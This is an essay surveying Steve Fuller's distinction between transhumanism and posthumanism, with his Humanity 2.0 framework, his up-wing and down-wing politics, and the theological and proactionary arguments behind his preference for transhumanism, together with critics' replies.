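# Steve Fuller's distinction between transhumanism and posthumanism

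## Fuller and the several meanings of the two words

Steve Fuller (born 1959) is an American philosopher and sociologist at the University of Warwick in England. He treats "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" as names for opposed programmes, though many writers use them almost interchangeably. He uses "transhumanism" for the project of extending the most distinctively human capacities without limit, even if that requires altering the human body or leaving it behind. He uses "posthumanism" for the view that humans deserve no privileged standing over other beings and should see themselves as one part of nature. Other writers use "transhumanism" in roughly the same way, but not everyone shares his sense of "posthumanism". The noun "posthuman" adds to the confusion because transhumanists use it for the being they hope to become.

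Fuller trained in the history and philosophy of science and made his name in social epistemology, the study of how societies organise knowledge and how they ought to. He founded the journal *Social Epistemology* in 1987, published his first book under the same title a year later and, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Steve Fuller*, holds Warwick's Auguste Comte Chair in the subject. After 2000 his interest moved from the organisation of knowledge to the knower. Remedios and Dusek's *Knowing Humanity in the Social World* (2018) covers this later work, and Matiur Rahman's review of it in *The Financial Express*, *Humanity in the social world*, puts Fuller's new question as "What kind of being should the knower be?" From 2006 to 2009 Fuller was the British partner in a European Union project on "converging technologies", the plan to combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, information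 science and cognitive science to enhance human beings. *Who will recognise Humanity 2.0*, Virtual Futures' report of a talk he gave in 2011, traces his interest in transhumanism to that project. Many people outside the field know him only for his 2005 testimony in defence of a Pennsylvania school district that had brought intelligent design, the doctrine that living things show the work of a designer, into its biology lessons.

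### Humanism and two ways past it

Transhumanism and posthumanism both start from humanism, which in this debate has little to do with the atheist organisations that use the name. In 2015 the legal philosopher John Danaher summarised the philosopher David Roden's definitions for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think-tank with which Fuller is affiliated. Danaher describes humanism as any view that privileges humans over other forms of life. The privilege usually rests on a faculty that only humans supposedly have, such as reason, consciousness, autonomy, humour or likeness to God.

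Central to Fuller's distinction is human exceptionalism, the claim that humans differ from other animals in a way that gives them special standing. A difference alone doesn't give them that standing. Bats are the only mammals that truly fly, and nobody concludes that they outrank other mammals. The exceptionalist also has to argue that the human difference justifies treating humans by different rules.

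Some philosophers describe humanism in stronger terms. Sharon (2012), in *A Cartography of the Posthuman*, takes it to be the belief in a basic divide between humans and the rest of the world, which gives rise to further divides between subject and object, nature and culture, and the natural and the artificial. On her account, a person who has never explicitly ranked humans above animals can still be a humanist if they picture the human being as an independent self that stands apart from its surroundings and uses tools on them.

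People who find humanism too limited or too proud have moved away from it in two ways. Some still believe that humans are exceptional but don't think we need to keep our present bodies. They argue that if reason, foresight and self-control make humans special, we should have more of these abilities than an ageing primate brain can supply. Others think humanism was wrong to rank humans above other beings, and that greater intelligence or longer life would not correct this mistake.

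Transhumanism is the wish to enhance human attributes. The biologist Julian Huxley gave the word its present sense in the 1950s. As Fuller recalls in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, Huxley held that growing knowledge of genes and environment obliges humans to stop following evolution blindly and start steering it. The people who revived the name in the 1990s, among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More, thought at least as much about moving human minds from carbon to silicon. Borrowing from the philosopher David Pearce, Danaher summarises the aims of transhumanism as super-longevity, super-intelligence and super-wellbeing. He adds, following Roden, that transhumanists work well within humanism, since they largely want to enhance the attributes that humanists had always singled out.

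Official enthusiasm for enhancement has been similarly centred on humans. *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues, 2014) records Fuller's answers to a philosophy class at the University of North Texas. One of the teachers asked him about the US National Science Foundation's 2002 report, which set out an agenda for converging technologies. In retrospect, Fuller was struck by the report's "resolutely anthropocentric perspective" and found no serious discussion in it of the future of nature.

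### Who is a posthuman, and who is a posthumanist

The transhumanist's "posthuman" is a kind of being. The best-known definition comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In the 2003 wording that Sharon quotes, a posthuman is someone whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically as to be "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". What is Transhumanism?'s *The Transhumanist FAQ* repeats this wording almost exactly. *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2013) defines a posthuman more exactly, as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a capacity far greater than any present human could reach without new technology. Bostrom considers three such capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. A person with an ordinary mind who stayed fit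 for five hundred years would therefore qualify.

Both definitions are based on how much a being can do. A reader could accept either one and hold any view on whether humans, or posthumans, rank above other animals.

In this vocabulary, the prefixes "trans-" and "post-" mark successive stages. The philosopher Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, explains that the transhuman is an intermediate form, already beyond human capacities and on the way to the posthuman. The transhumanist organisation Humanity+ writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that by applying technology to ourselves, "we can become posthuman". Anyone who learned the words this way would naturally assume that a posthumanist favours posthumans.

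In the humanities, "posthumanism" usually means something else. Herbrechter shows in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that the word is ambiguous because it can be divided in two ways. Posthuman-ism is talk about a being called the posthuman, which transhumanists certainly engage in. The other reading, post-humanism, is a way of thinking that comes after humanism and does not imply that humans will disappear. Critical posthumanism, the academic movement to which Herbrechter belongs, is post-humanism in this sense. Most readers will associate it with Rosi Braidotti, Donna Haraway and Cary Wolfe. Its members object to the humanist habit of defining the human as radically different from animals and objects. Many also reject Descartes's account of the self as a single rational mind set apart from the world it acts on, because it leaves out how mind, body and surroundings interact.

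Critical posthumanists also talk about "the posthuman", but seldom to predict the future. Herbrechter treats posthumans as figures that people invoke for political purposes, to show that the meaning of "human" has always been in dispute. On his reading of Braidotti, people whom the humanist notion of "man" never fully included may already be posthuman, even without any technology. A transhumanist and a critical posthumanist can therefore both say that the posthuman is here or on its way and mean different things by it.

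In her 2012 survey, Sharon sorts the literature into four posthumanisms. "Liberal" posthumanists such as Bostrom and Kurzweil welcome enhancement, while "dystopic" ones such as Francis Fukuyama want to protect human nature from it. "Radical" posthumanists such as Braidotti and Haraway welcome the new technologies because they blur the category of the human, and "methodological" ones look for better ways to analyse how people and things act together. The word "posthumanism" thus covers the transhumanists, their conservative opponents and the critics of both. But Sharon also argues that the division that matters is between humanists and non-humanists, whatever they think of the technology, which puts both Bostrom and Fukuyama among the humanists.

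Fuller draws a similar line to hers but labels the sides differently. He keeps "posthumanism" for people who have given up human privilege (a "species egalitarian view", as he called it in the 2011 talk), which is closer to Herbrechter's usage than to Bostrom's. But Fuller's term is wider than the academic movement, since he also applies it to a Darwinian outlook on life and to the more radical kind of Green politics. And Herbrechter insists that he wants to criticise a notion of the human without negating humans. He assigns them a special responsibility for the planet's other inhabitants, which seems to be more than plain species equality would allow.

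The two usages clashed in Fuller's exchange with the Texas class. A student, Carl Jacob, asked about Bostrom's simulation argument, one branch of which holds that almost no civilisation like ours ever reaches a "posthuman" stage. Fuller answered that he assumed Jacob meant "transhuman", and explained that Bostrom had written the piece before the distinction "became canonised". But the distinction is less settled than Fuller implied. Transhumanists still normally use "posthuman" as Bostrom did, and Herbrechter still speaks of a "conceptual mess". Even the biography of Fuller in Singularity Weblog's *Prof. Steve Fuller on Transhumanism* describes his books as concerned with a "post-" or "trans-" human future, as if the two prefixes were nearly interchangeable.

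Suppose a woman wants to upload her mind by having her brain scanned in enough detail that a computer can carry on her thinking after her body is gone. If this works and gives her a far longer life or a far quicker intellect, she will be a posthuman by Bostrom's definition. She is still not a posthumanist in Fuller's sense, because she wants her memory, reasoning and plans to continue and grow. She is ready to give up her body because she values those powers so highly and regards the body as replaceable equipment for running them.

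Kurzweil is the real-life case. In FUTURES Podcast's *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2020), Fuller compares him with Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing who wants people to live indefinitely in the biological bodies they were born with. Fuller calls the two projects "completely contrary" but counts both men as transhumanists, so whether someone wants to keep or discard the biological body doesn't settle whether they are a transhumanist. Both men treat the body as a "platform" for human capacities, and they differ over which platform is best.

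To become a posthumanist in Fuller's sense, the woman would have to stop believing that reason and foresight entitle those who have them to a special place. She could do this without any technology, and she would then have much less reason to want the upload. Danaher observes that critical posthumanists often scoff at mind-uploading because it seems to them to assume a detachable Cartesian mind, which they deny exists.

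The example depends on Fuller's loose use of "human". If the word means a member of *Homo sapiens*, the uploaded woman is no longer human, and it is odd to say that she carries humanity further. In *Who are 'You' in the Future of Humanity?*, Fuller considers letting "human" go back to being a vague predicate, one that has generally implied the capacity to be educated, and he told the Texas students that animals and machines are likely to count as human one day. A critic who ties humanity to a species or a living body would classify the uploader differently.

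### Humanity 1.0 and Humanity 2.0

Fuller's other pair of terms borrows the numbering of software releases. Humanity 1.0 is the human condition as people have understood it until now, which the 2011 talk calls "we". Humanity 2.0 is what may follow. In the *Observer*'s interview *It's time for Humanity 2.0* (2011), Fuller defined it as a view of what humans are in which the "normal human body" is no longer a fixed starting point. He explained that ecologists, geneticists and students of evolution keep finding more continuity between humans and the rest of nature, which makes it easy to conclude that being human is overrated. Meanwhile, engineers keep finding ways to amplify the capacities that have traditionally set humans apart. He told the paper that Humanity 2.0 "is about dealing with this tension".

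Fuller's examples in the interview go beyond future machines to include plant and animal breeding, eyeglasses, telescopes and the hours people spend at computers when they might be with one another. He called Humanity 2.0 less a matter of powerful technology than "a state of mind" in which people see their lives fulfilled in things that lack a human body. When the interviewer suggested that Archimedes would already take us for Humanity 3.0, Fuller partly agreed. He answered that the Greeks generally thought of humanity as something ordinary *Homo sapiens* might attain with the right character and training, so even what we take for granted as Humanity 1.0 would have impressed Archimedes.

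Fuller does not always use "Humanity 2.0" in the same sense. In the *Observer* definition, Humanity 2.0 includes both the pull towards nature and the pull towards enhancement. Francis Remedios read the book *Humanity 2.0* in the same way in his 2013 review for LSE Review of Books, describing its problem as a humanity divided between its animal nature and its search for transcendence. But in the Virtual Futures talk, also from 2011, Fuller applied the term only to the transhumanist picture and said that the posthumanist one contains no Humanity 2.0, "just post-humanity". He probably uses the phrase sometimes for the predicament in which people must choose and sometimes for the choice he favours.

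Fuller draws the distinction in a fairly small group of works. *The New Sociological Imagination* (2006) predates his use of this vocabulary but already describes humans as naturally dissatisfied beings. *Humanity 2.0* (2011) defends humanity's distinctiveness as biology and technology change its boundaries, and *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012) is the sequel. *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), written with Veronika Lipinska, bases transhumanism on a welcoming attitude to risk. *Nietzschean Meditations* (2020) discusses what aspiring transhumanists will have to face when they remake their bodies and try to put off death. The essay on Sorgner, which replies to a 2022 book, objects to a transhumanism open only to biological humans.

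## Where Fuller draws the line

Since 2011, Fuller has sorted views of the human future by whether they keep and extend the powers that set humans apart or give up the claim that those powers entitle humans to a special standing. His vocabulary has changed, but he has applied much the same test throughout.

### Two poles, then two directions

In the 2011 talk that Virtual Futures reported, Fuller asked, with the history of science in mind, whether the beings we hope to become would have any kinship with us. Scientists like to believe that Newton or Archimedes would recognise today's work as a continuation of their own, and he argued that science owes much of its legitimacy to this belief. He called the whole effort "stepping-up humanity" and said that transhumanism was the appropriate name for it. He said posthumanists drop out of the effort because they respect life in general but not the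 qualities that distinguish humans.

*Humanity 2.0*, published later that year, framed the choice as one between animals and God. In his review for LSE Review of Books, Remedios gives the present-day poles as Peter Singer's animal liberation and Kurzweil's "spiritual machines". Singer, a philosopher, argues that equal suffering counts equally, whatever the species. Remedios also reports that Fuller understands humanity as organised resistance to natural selection, sustained through collective projects such as Christianity, the university and the state. If that is right, being human takes continued effort, and a society that stopped making it could lose its humanity.

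This helps to explain why Fuller treats posthumanism as a condition people might end up in, as well as an opinion they might hold. In the exchange that Brown and colleagues published, he told the Texas class that we could become "post-human" simply by reintegrating with nature and letting our distinctly human features diminish. He also warned that whenever we demonise or disown science and technology, we begin "the long march back to the apes".

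Fuller's choice between Singer and Kurzweil has no obvious place for someone who thinks humans are special because of their compassion or moral responsibility and who has little interest in enhancement. In 2012, a Times Higher Education reviewer of *Humanity 2.0*, who took Fuller to be placing human and divine intelligence on a single continuum, complained that Fuller considers only techno-scientific progress.

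*Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* followed in 2012 as the middle volume of what Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), John Danaher's podcast, calls a trilogy. Fuller (2012) states the distinction more compactly in *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, a newspaper column for the opinion service Project Syndicate. He describes humanity's understanding of itself as moving in "two diametrically opposed directions", one back to "our humble animal origins" and the other away from our evolutionary past, by re-engineering human biology or replacing it with something more durable.

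Fuller called both directions "Humanity 2.0". Mason (2017), in *VF003 Transhumanism and Risk*, quotes him as saying there are "two ways to go on Humanity 2.0", the transhuman and the posthuman. The narrower sense of the term in the 2011 talk now looks like the exception.

### The body as a platform

In *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura* (2013), Fuller defined transhumanism as the pursuit of "the indefinite projection of our most distinctly human qualities" for its own sake. He also used this definition to identify the movement's opponents, typically "Greens", who blame humanity's present crises on its attempts to deny what it shares with the rest of nature. He did not use the word "posthumanism" in the essay, but these Greens are posthumanists in his sense of the term.

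Most of the essay is about a choice that transhumanists face among themselves, which Fuller explains by comparing horses and cars. He imagines people in 1900 who want to travel faster. A faster horse might need more skill to handle and more feed, and it would produce more manure, but society already knew how to deal with these problems. The car was new, and improving it would probably enclose the traveller more, pollute more, and eventually change people's relationship with nature. Nobody really faced this choice in 1900, because people assumed that the horse had reached the limits of its performance. With better genetics, an investor might reasonably have backed a genetically modified horse against the car.

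Fuller thinks the twenty-first century may offer us the choice that people missed in 1900. We could modify our genes, which is like breeding the better horse, or leave the bodies we were born with altogether, which is like buying the car. He puts Julian Huxley with the investors in horses, because Huxley hoped to improve human heredity but never imagined human life outside a carbon-based body. The "Henry Fords of our transhuman future" are the people who would move minds into silicon.

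Both kinds of investor want to travel further and faster, so both are transhumanists. The posthumanist in the story is a third figure who objects to mechanical transport on principle, because of what Fuller calls a nostalgic view of humanity's oneness with nature.

Someone who buys a car remains the same person, but uploading is comparable only if the person and the body were separate all along, which critics of uploading deny. Fuller doesn't argue the point in the essay. He concedes that few people share Kurzweil's dream of uploading human consciousness by 2050, but adds that people are already "voting with their feet" by spending so much of their time on the internet. This is weak evidence that they want to leave their bodies, since people who spend every evening online still take care of them.

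The horse and the car both illustrate Fuller's idea of the body as a platform. In computing, a platform is the system on which a program runs, and the same program can often run on several. For Fuller, the body similarly supports a set of capacities (in 2013 he called them "functionalities") that another medium might support better. In his 2020 interview with FUTURES Podcast, he traced the idea to mid-nineteenth-century medicine. Before then, he said, doctors mostly helped people cope with a natural cycle of birth, maturity, decline and death. Later doctors came to think the body should keep performing indefinitely, like a perpetual motion machine. In his account, transhumanists continue this project with gene technology, drugs and implants.

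In the same interview, Fuller likened de Grey's project to the horse and Kurzweil's to the car. De Grey's project will attract anyone who thinks that having a human body and human senses is a large part of being human. Kurzweil's requires a more abstract idea of the human, which Fuller believes is older. From the Greeks until about the eighteenth century, he said, "human" meant a set of properties that not every upright ape was eligible to acquire. People who thought this way saw the body as a source of resistance that they had to mould. That view leads more easily to the question of whether silicon would support those properties better than the body does.

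The two pairs don't match exactly, because de Grey wants to keep people alive in their existing bodies, whereas the modified horse stood for changing the body. Fuller also remarked that neither man offers a proper cyborg vision, in which flesh and machine combine.

If the body is a platform, people should in principle be free to choose one. Transhumanists call this morphological freedom, the right to take any bodily form one wishes so long as others keep the same right. Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, observed that transhumanists put far more effort into extending capacities such as longevity, memory storage and computational power than into explaining why the enhanced individual would still be the same person. They care about being who they want to be now, rather than remaining themselves over time.

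This seems to clash with the 2011 talk, in which Fuller worried about our kinship with our successors. The two positions are compatible if he cares about the continuity of humanity as a whole rather than of each person. He had told the Texas students that the winners from scientific risk may be "others with whom we identify", perhaps in the future, and that this ability to identify with other generations is much of what makes us human.

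### Up and down in place of left and right

Fuller expects politics to divide mainly over attitudes to human limits. His 2012 column begins with the French National Assembly after the revolution of 1789, where the supporters of King and Church sat to the president's right and their opponents to the left. He suspects this left-right division has become obsolete and cites falling turnout in most democracies as a sign.

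He proposes instead a division between precautionary and proactionary attitudes to risk. Precautionary policymakers concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes, while proactionary ones pursue the best opportunities and try to learn from failures. Precautionary thinkers also want a "sustainable" humanity, with fewer people who each have less impact on the planet, whereas proactionary thinkers would happily let the population grow indefinitely, as a series of experiments in living.

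In Fuller's view the old right and the old left each contain two groups that don't belong together. He predicts that the four groups will pair off differently, which would turn the political axis by ninety degrees:

| | From the old right | From the old left |
|---|---|---|
| Up-wing (proactionary, "Black") | Libertarians | Technocrats |
| Down-wing (precautionary, "Green") | Traditionalists | Communitarians |

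Fuller explained the names "up-wing" and "black" in *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* (2014), an interview with Breakthrough, an American think-tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems. "Up-wing" comes from the Iranian futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030. He believed that progressive thinkers should treat the whole cosmos as humanity's to shape, and that people could settle elsewhere if the Earth had too many of them. "Black" comes from "black sky thinking", a play on "blue sky" research. Blue-sky research starts from unorthodox assumptions about the world, and black-sky thinking adds unorthodox assumptions about what sort of beings we are. Greens, by contrast, see the Earth as the ultimate limit on human aspirations.

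*The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller's book with Lipinska, came out the same year. Fuller told Breakthrough that it explores how the shift from left and right to up and down happened. According to New Books Network's summary, the book also discusses humanity's privilege as a species and the idea of treating our genes as a capital investment.

Fuller only later connected the political axis with the words "transhumanism" and "posthumanism", neither of which he used in the 2012 column. In 2017 he published "The Posthuman and the Transhuman as Alternative Mappings of the Space of Political Possibility" in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. The title already presents the two as rival maps of what politics could achieve. In the 2020 interview he explicitly associated up-wingers with transhumanists and down-wingers with posthumanists. He explained that left and right had competed for control of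 the state, but that the state has mattered less to people, especially the young, since the end of the Cold War. He saw young people gathering around technophiles at one end and around Greta Thunberg and Extinction Rebellion at the other.

His evidence for a realignment was slight. When the Breakthrough Institute's staff interviewed him in 2014 and asked for signs of it, he pointed to a magazine article about Pope Francis's environmentalism and to the Institute itself. He admitted that it would be easier to get the relevant elites to write an up-wing manifesto than to win elections with one. Silicon Valley's libertarians were trying to get beyond the reach of states, while progressive technocrats still depended on the unions. The up-down axis describes arguments about technology and the environment fairly well, but it has not yet come true as a forecast of party politics. Twelve years later,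 most voters in most democracies still choose between parties of the left and the right.

He has also changed his mind about where the welfare state belongs. In 2012 he wrote that the welfare state had promised a secure existence for however many children people chose to have, and that both camps dismiss this promise as a twentieth-century fantasy. By 2014 he was calling the welfare state more proactionary than precautionary, because governments had intervened so boldly in health and education to prepare citizens for the future. In 2020 he said that transhumanists would need "some kind of welfare state idea" to stop enhancement from exaggerating existing inequalities, so his up-wing politics is not simply about free markets.

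A more serious difficulty is that the political axis doesn't always match the definition behind it. In 2020 Fuller placed Pope Francis among the down-wingers, because Francis tied justice for the environment to justice for the poor. But Francis also taught that God made humans in his own image, which is a strong claim that humans have special standing. So he shared the down-wingers' attitude to limits without holding a posthumanist view of what humans are. Many religious and conservative opponents of enhancement are in the same position.

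### Cases on and near the line

By Fuller's test, whether gene editing is transhumanist or posthumanist depends on the reason for it. Parents who edited their daughter's genes to give her a better memory would be transhumanists of Huxley's kind. Suppose they instead used the same technology to make her unusually small so that she would need less food and land. They would be posthumanists if they did this because they believed that humans had taken more than one species' fair share.

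But Fuller also speaks well of ecomodernism, a high-tech environmentalism. In the 2020 interview, he presented it as showing how exceptional humans are by doing more with less. Parents who made their daughter small for that reason would count as transhumanists again. Because the test depends on people's reasons, it works better for classifying arguments than technologies or laws.

Fuller's 2016 article complicates the seemingly easy case of the uploaded mind, whose owner wants to keep reasoning and planning with greater powers. He notes that a brain uses far less energy than a computer simulating it, but human brains are so alike that one computer could simulate many, with each extra brain needing less energy than the last. A thousand simulated people might then use no more energy than one living person. They would in effect share a body, and they might pick up versions of one another's memories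 until they merged into a hive mind like the Borg in *Star Trek*.

Fuller discusses this as a problem for libertarians and for political representation, and he doesn't suggest that the hive has become posthumanist. Whether it has depends on which qualities are distinctively human, and he has no fixed list. In 2020 he named consciousness, rationality and control, all of which the hive might have in abundance. But he had told the Texas students that autonomy is "a bottom-line condition for humanity", and the hive's members might have very little of it.

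An ecologist who denies that humans have any priority over other species is a posthumanist by definition, and would disagree sharply with Fuller about extinction. Fuller told Breakthrough that biodiversity has functional rather than intrinsic value. He could accept the loss of a species if its genetic material were preserved, the way its members lived were recorded, and scientists were able to bring it back. The ecologist would object that a frozen genome and a film archive are no substitute for a living population, however useful they might be to humans.

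For Fuller, a posthumanist can also welcome runaway technology, so enthusiasm for machines is not what separates the two groups. His example is the British philosopher Nick Land, whose "Dark Enlightenment" he calls an "evil twin of transhumanism". According to Fuller, Land agrees with Kurzweil that technological change is accelerating, but expects it to end in catastrophe. Fuller says Land welcomes this because the survivors will see themselves as one species among others and live more humbly. This may oversimplify Land, who has written more about machine intelligence escaping human control than about humble survivors.

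David Pearce, the philosopher behind the three "supers" of transhumanism, is harder to place. He wants to use biotechnology to make people happier and more intelligent, but he also wants to abolish suffering in other animals and refuses to rank their interests below ours merely because of their species. Fuller's test treats extending distinctively human powers and keeping the special standing they are supposed to confer as a single question, but Pearce supports only the first.

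The last case is an animal raised to human capacities. Science fiction writers call this "uplift", a term Fuller credits to the novelist David Brin. In the 2016 article, Fuller describes uplift as an extension of animal rights, from protecting animals to empowering them until they can deal with humans as equals in politics and trade. An uplifted chimpanzee would be a success for transhumanism, because it would gain standing by acquiring the powers humans prize. A species egalitarian would say that the chimpanzee deserved equal standing before anyone altered it.

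Fuller has since proposed a way of deciding such cases, which he calls "Turing Test 2.0" in his 2022 essay on the future of humanity. He describes the original test as meant to tell the computer from the human. Under the new one, any being that meets the criteria for humanity would count as human, whatever its material origins. In *Symmetry in World-Historic Perspective* (2022), he predicts that societies will increasingly have to decide whether to include animals and machines on grounds such as sentience, consciousness and intelligence. In both works, being human doesn't depend on belonging to *Homo sapiens*, but a being must still meet a standard, and species egalitarians reject any such standard.

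Fuller discussed the redefined Turing test again on 16 February 2023, at a public event in London with two other transhumanists. The programme of FUTURES Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future w/ Elise Bohan, Prof. Steve Fuller & Anders Sandberg* (2023) also included a segment on transhumanism versus posthumanism. That appears to be the most recent time he discussed the two terms by name. His latest book, *Media and the Power of Knowledge*, is about digital media.

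## Why Fuller sides with the transhumanists

A reader could accept Fuller's distinction and still choose posthumanism. Fuller chooses transhumanism largely because he thinks humans resemble God, and he draws on that belief when he writes about science, evolution and risk. Some of his arguments would fail without it, while others depend on it much less.

### The image of God

According to Genesis, God made humans in his own image and likeness. Fuller takes this as a claim about what humans can do, whereas many Christians take it to mean that every human being has a special dignity. In *Social Epistemology Transformed*, the historian William Lynch (2016) quotes Fuller as writing that "humans are gods in the making".

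Fuller's argument depends on a medieval dispute over whether a word like "wise" means the same thing when applied to God as when applied to Socrates. Thomas Aquinas held that such words apply to God only by analogy, as *Duns Scotus's Entangled Doctrines of Univocity, Freedom, and the Powers* (2024) explains. John Duns Scotus (1266–1308) disagreed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus*, he defended concepts that are "univocal" to God and creatures, meaning they apply to both in the same sense.

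According to Remedios, Fuller takes this to mean that humans differ from God in kind for Aquinas but only in degree for Scotus. If Aquinas is right, a physicist who spends her life learning physics never comes to know anything in the way that God knows it, whereas if Fuller's Scotus is right, she already has a little of the knowledge God has without limit, and each discovery gives her more. On this view, God gave humans a smaller share of his own knowledge and power, and they can become more like him by enlarging it. Fuller treats extending human powers and defending human standing as a single question because he thinks both follow from the likeness to God.

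Scotus would probably have resisted the conclusion. *Scotus, Aquinas, & Radical Orthodoxy* describes how he worked to protect God's otherness by insisting that God is infinite and simple (without parts). A mind that grows by finite steps remains finite, however many steps it takes. Fuller could answer that he only needs humans to know more than they do now, but he would still have to show that it is good to try to become more like God.

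Fuller draws on Augustine to support his side. In a 2020 interview with FUTURES Podcast, he credited Augustine with the view that humans are fallen gods rather than superior animals, and that they keep bumbling towards the state they lost. This is a strained reading. Augustine blamed the Fall on pride, and in Genesis the serpent tempts Eve by promising that she will be like God, so a Christian could conclude that transhumanists are repeating the original sin.

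Another difficulty is that Fuller wants to increase only some of God's attributes. In *Blank and Pitiless*, a review of *Nietzschean Meditations*, the philosopher Robert Frodeman (2020) complains that Fuller's God is all-knowing and all-manipulating rather than all-caring. Scotus's reasoning can't justify this choice, since it covers goodness as well as knowledge. Fuller's earlier reply to Lynch, *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (2016), partly explains it. The reply describes, with evident sympathy, a Protestant tradition in which compassion is a virtue only when it is useful, and can do harm by making people feel safe when they are in danger.

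### Science, Darwin and the Dover trial

Fuller also argues that belief in humanity's likeness to God made modern science possible. He repeated the argument in January 2026 in *Professor Steve Fuller on the Rich Tradition of Intelligent Design*, an episode of ID the Future, a podcast from the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. He said that doing physics as Newton did first required believing that one set of laws governs the universe and that human minds can discover it. He traced the first belief to the idea of God as a lawgiver and the second to the idea that humans are made in God's image. In his view, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism also recognise an order in the universe but hold that it eludes human understanding.

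Remedios objects that many Western scientists have no such motive, and that scientists in China and India did not grow up as Christians. Fuller can reply that they joined an enterprise that believers started. If so, belief may have helped science begin, but it doesn't follow that science still needs it.

He made a version of this argument when he testified on 24 October 2005 in the case that parents had brought against the Dover school district. In the transcript, The Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, he said that intelligent design is science, not religion or creationism. He called himself a naturalist, someone who thinks the methods of the natural sciences can in principle explain everything, and suggested that a culture may need to start from something like monotheism before it takes scientific questions seriously. According to ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Scientific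 Revolution 101* (2005), written from the parents' side, he also said that belief in evolution tends to make people "sit around and wait to die". He did not testify that intelligent design was true. When a lawyer asked whether he considered it the better explanation of life, he answered that its supporters hadn't developed it enough for anyone to judge, according to an extract in Butterflies and Wheels' *Fuller Transcript*.

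The judge ruled against the district, finding that teaching intelligent design in public schools violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion, according to NCSE's *The judge in Kitzmiller v. Dover reminisces*. He cited Fuller against the district, which had called him as a witness, because Fuller had testified that the movement aims to change the ground rules of science to include the supernatural. In ID the Future's podcast *20 Years After Dover* (2026), Fuller still defended his support for the district's policy. But when the host suggested that one could infer a designer without any theology, Fuller disagreed and said that theology "can't quite be taken off the table". That is hard to reconcile with his testimony that intelligent design is not inherently religious.

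Fuller's history of science is compatible with Darwin's account of human origins, but Fuller argues separately that natural selection cannot explain science. Natural selection should give animals knowledge that helps them survive and reproduce where they live. Scientists, however, state laws that hold at the centre of black holes, where nobody will ever go, and their discoveries have also exposed humanity to nuclear war and ecological crisis. In 2020 he challenged evolutionary psychologists to explain this. He said that a Darwinian animal would try to stay in balance with its surroundings, and that only "some wannabe God" would behave as humans do.

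Lynch replies that an ability can evolve for one purpose and later serve another, which biologists call exaptation. For example, writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read, so children learn to read by using older abilities for sight and speech. Lynch (2021), *Zombie Epistemology*, explains science in the same way. Humans have minds adapted to the problems of the Pleistocene, a long childhood in which to absorb what earlier generations learned, and institutions that help them work around inborn mistakes about things like motion and complex systems.

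Lynch has the stronger argument because he can explain both why people are able to do science and why they find it difficult. If God had designed human minds to understand the laws of nature, people would presumably not misjudge how a thrown ball moves, although Fuller could blame the Fall for that. In his 2016 reply, Fuller wrote that the interesting question about evolution is whether humans can understand, control and direct it to flourish indefinitely. He thought a "yes" would go against Darwin and support the Bible. But a Darwinian can also say yes, since, as Lynch points out, Darwin himself believed that breeders could produce real novelties.

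### The Huxleys and the duty to direct evolution

Two of Fuller's heroes on this question were the Darwinians Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender in Victorian Britain, and Julian Huxley, Thomas's grandson. In his 2013 essay on the horse and the car, Fuller presents them as answering a serious objection to human exceptionalism. The objection is that if natural selection applies to every species, humans should expect to die out like the rest, and any promise of something better looks empty.

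Thomas Henry Huxley argued that only humans can push back against natural selection. Fuller thinks he had law and medicine in mind. Courts, for example, developed ideas of justice more complex than an eye for an eye. Julian Huxley believed humans have a duty to steer evolution because they are the only species able to understand the whole process.

This argument has the advantage of not depending on God, but it isn't enough to justify transhumanism. Suppose only one engineer in a valley understands how the dam works. She probably has a duty to look after it, but she needn't build it higher. Similarly, someone could accept that humans have a special responsibility for life on Earth and fulfill it by protecting other species and leaving human biology alone. Herbrechter gives humans such a responsibility without being a transhumanist.

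### Risk and suffering

Fuller prefers enhancement to protection largely because of his proactionary attitude to risk. He took the proactionary principle from Max More, who had written an article about it, as the philosopher Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson (2018) notes in *On a Study of Steve Fuller*. In an interview with Joseph Savirimuthu in *Our Digital Futures*, Fuller said that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict science and technology. He thinks history supports this, because humans tend to beat the odds and end up stronger, however much harm they suffer in the short term.

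Fuller justifies accepting the harm with a form of theodicy, the attempt to show that evil has a place in a larger plan. He follows the philosopher Leibniz in thinking that what looks like evil is a form of human ignorance. If so, people can learn from evil as they learn from other errors, by letting it happen, making use of it and preventing it the next time. For example, a drug trial that injures its first volunteers may save later patients. Fuller admitted to Savirimuthu that in the saying "Whatever does not kill me makes me stronger", the two uses of "me" may refer to different people.

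Lynch objects to this. He predicts that many people would suffer chemical poisoning, ruined health or mental derangement so that a select few could become Humanity 2.0. He argues that theodicy can excuse any amount of suffering, and he finds it hard to believe that anyone could fit the Gulag and the Holocaust into a larger plan. Fuller considers the industrial revolution worth the harm it caused, but Frodeman similarly objects that the workers who died in the mills would probably not have agreed to die for the comfort of later generations.

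In his reply, Fuller conceded that the God of theodicy may be "quite rational and efficient but not very compassionate". He suggested that Darwin, grieving for his daughter, gave up on God because he couldn't have a personal relationship with a being so indifferent to individual lives. But Fuller defended looking at humanity as a whole, which he called both democratic and godlike because it counts each person equally. This doesn't answer Lynch's objection. A planner can count everyone equally and still decide that a few thousand deaths are acceptable, and Fuller himself noted that majorities can dominate minorities in the same way.

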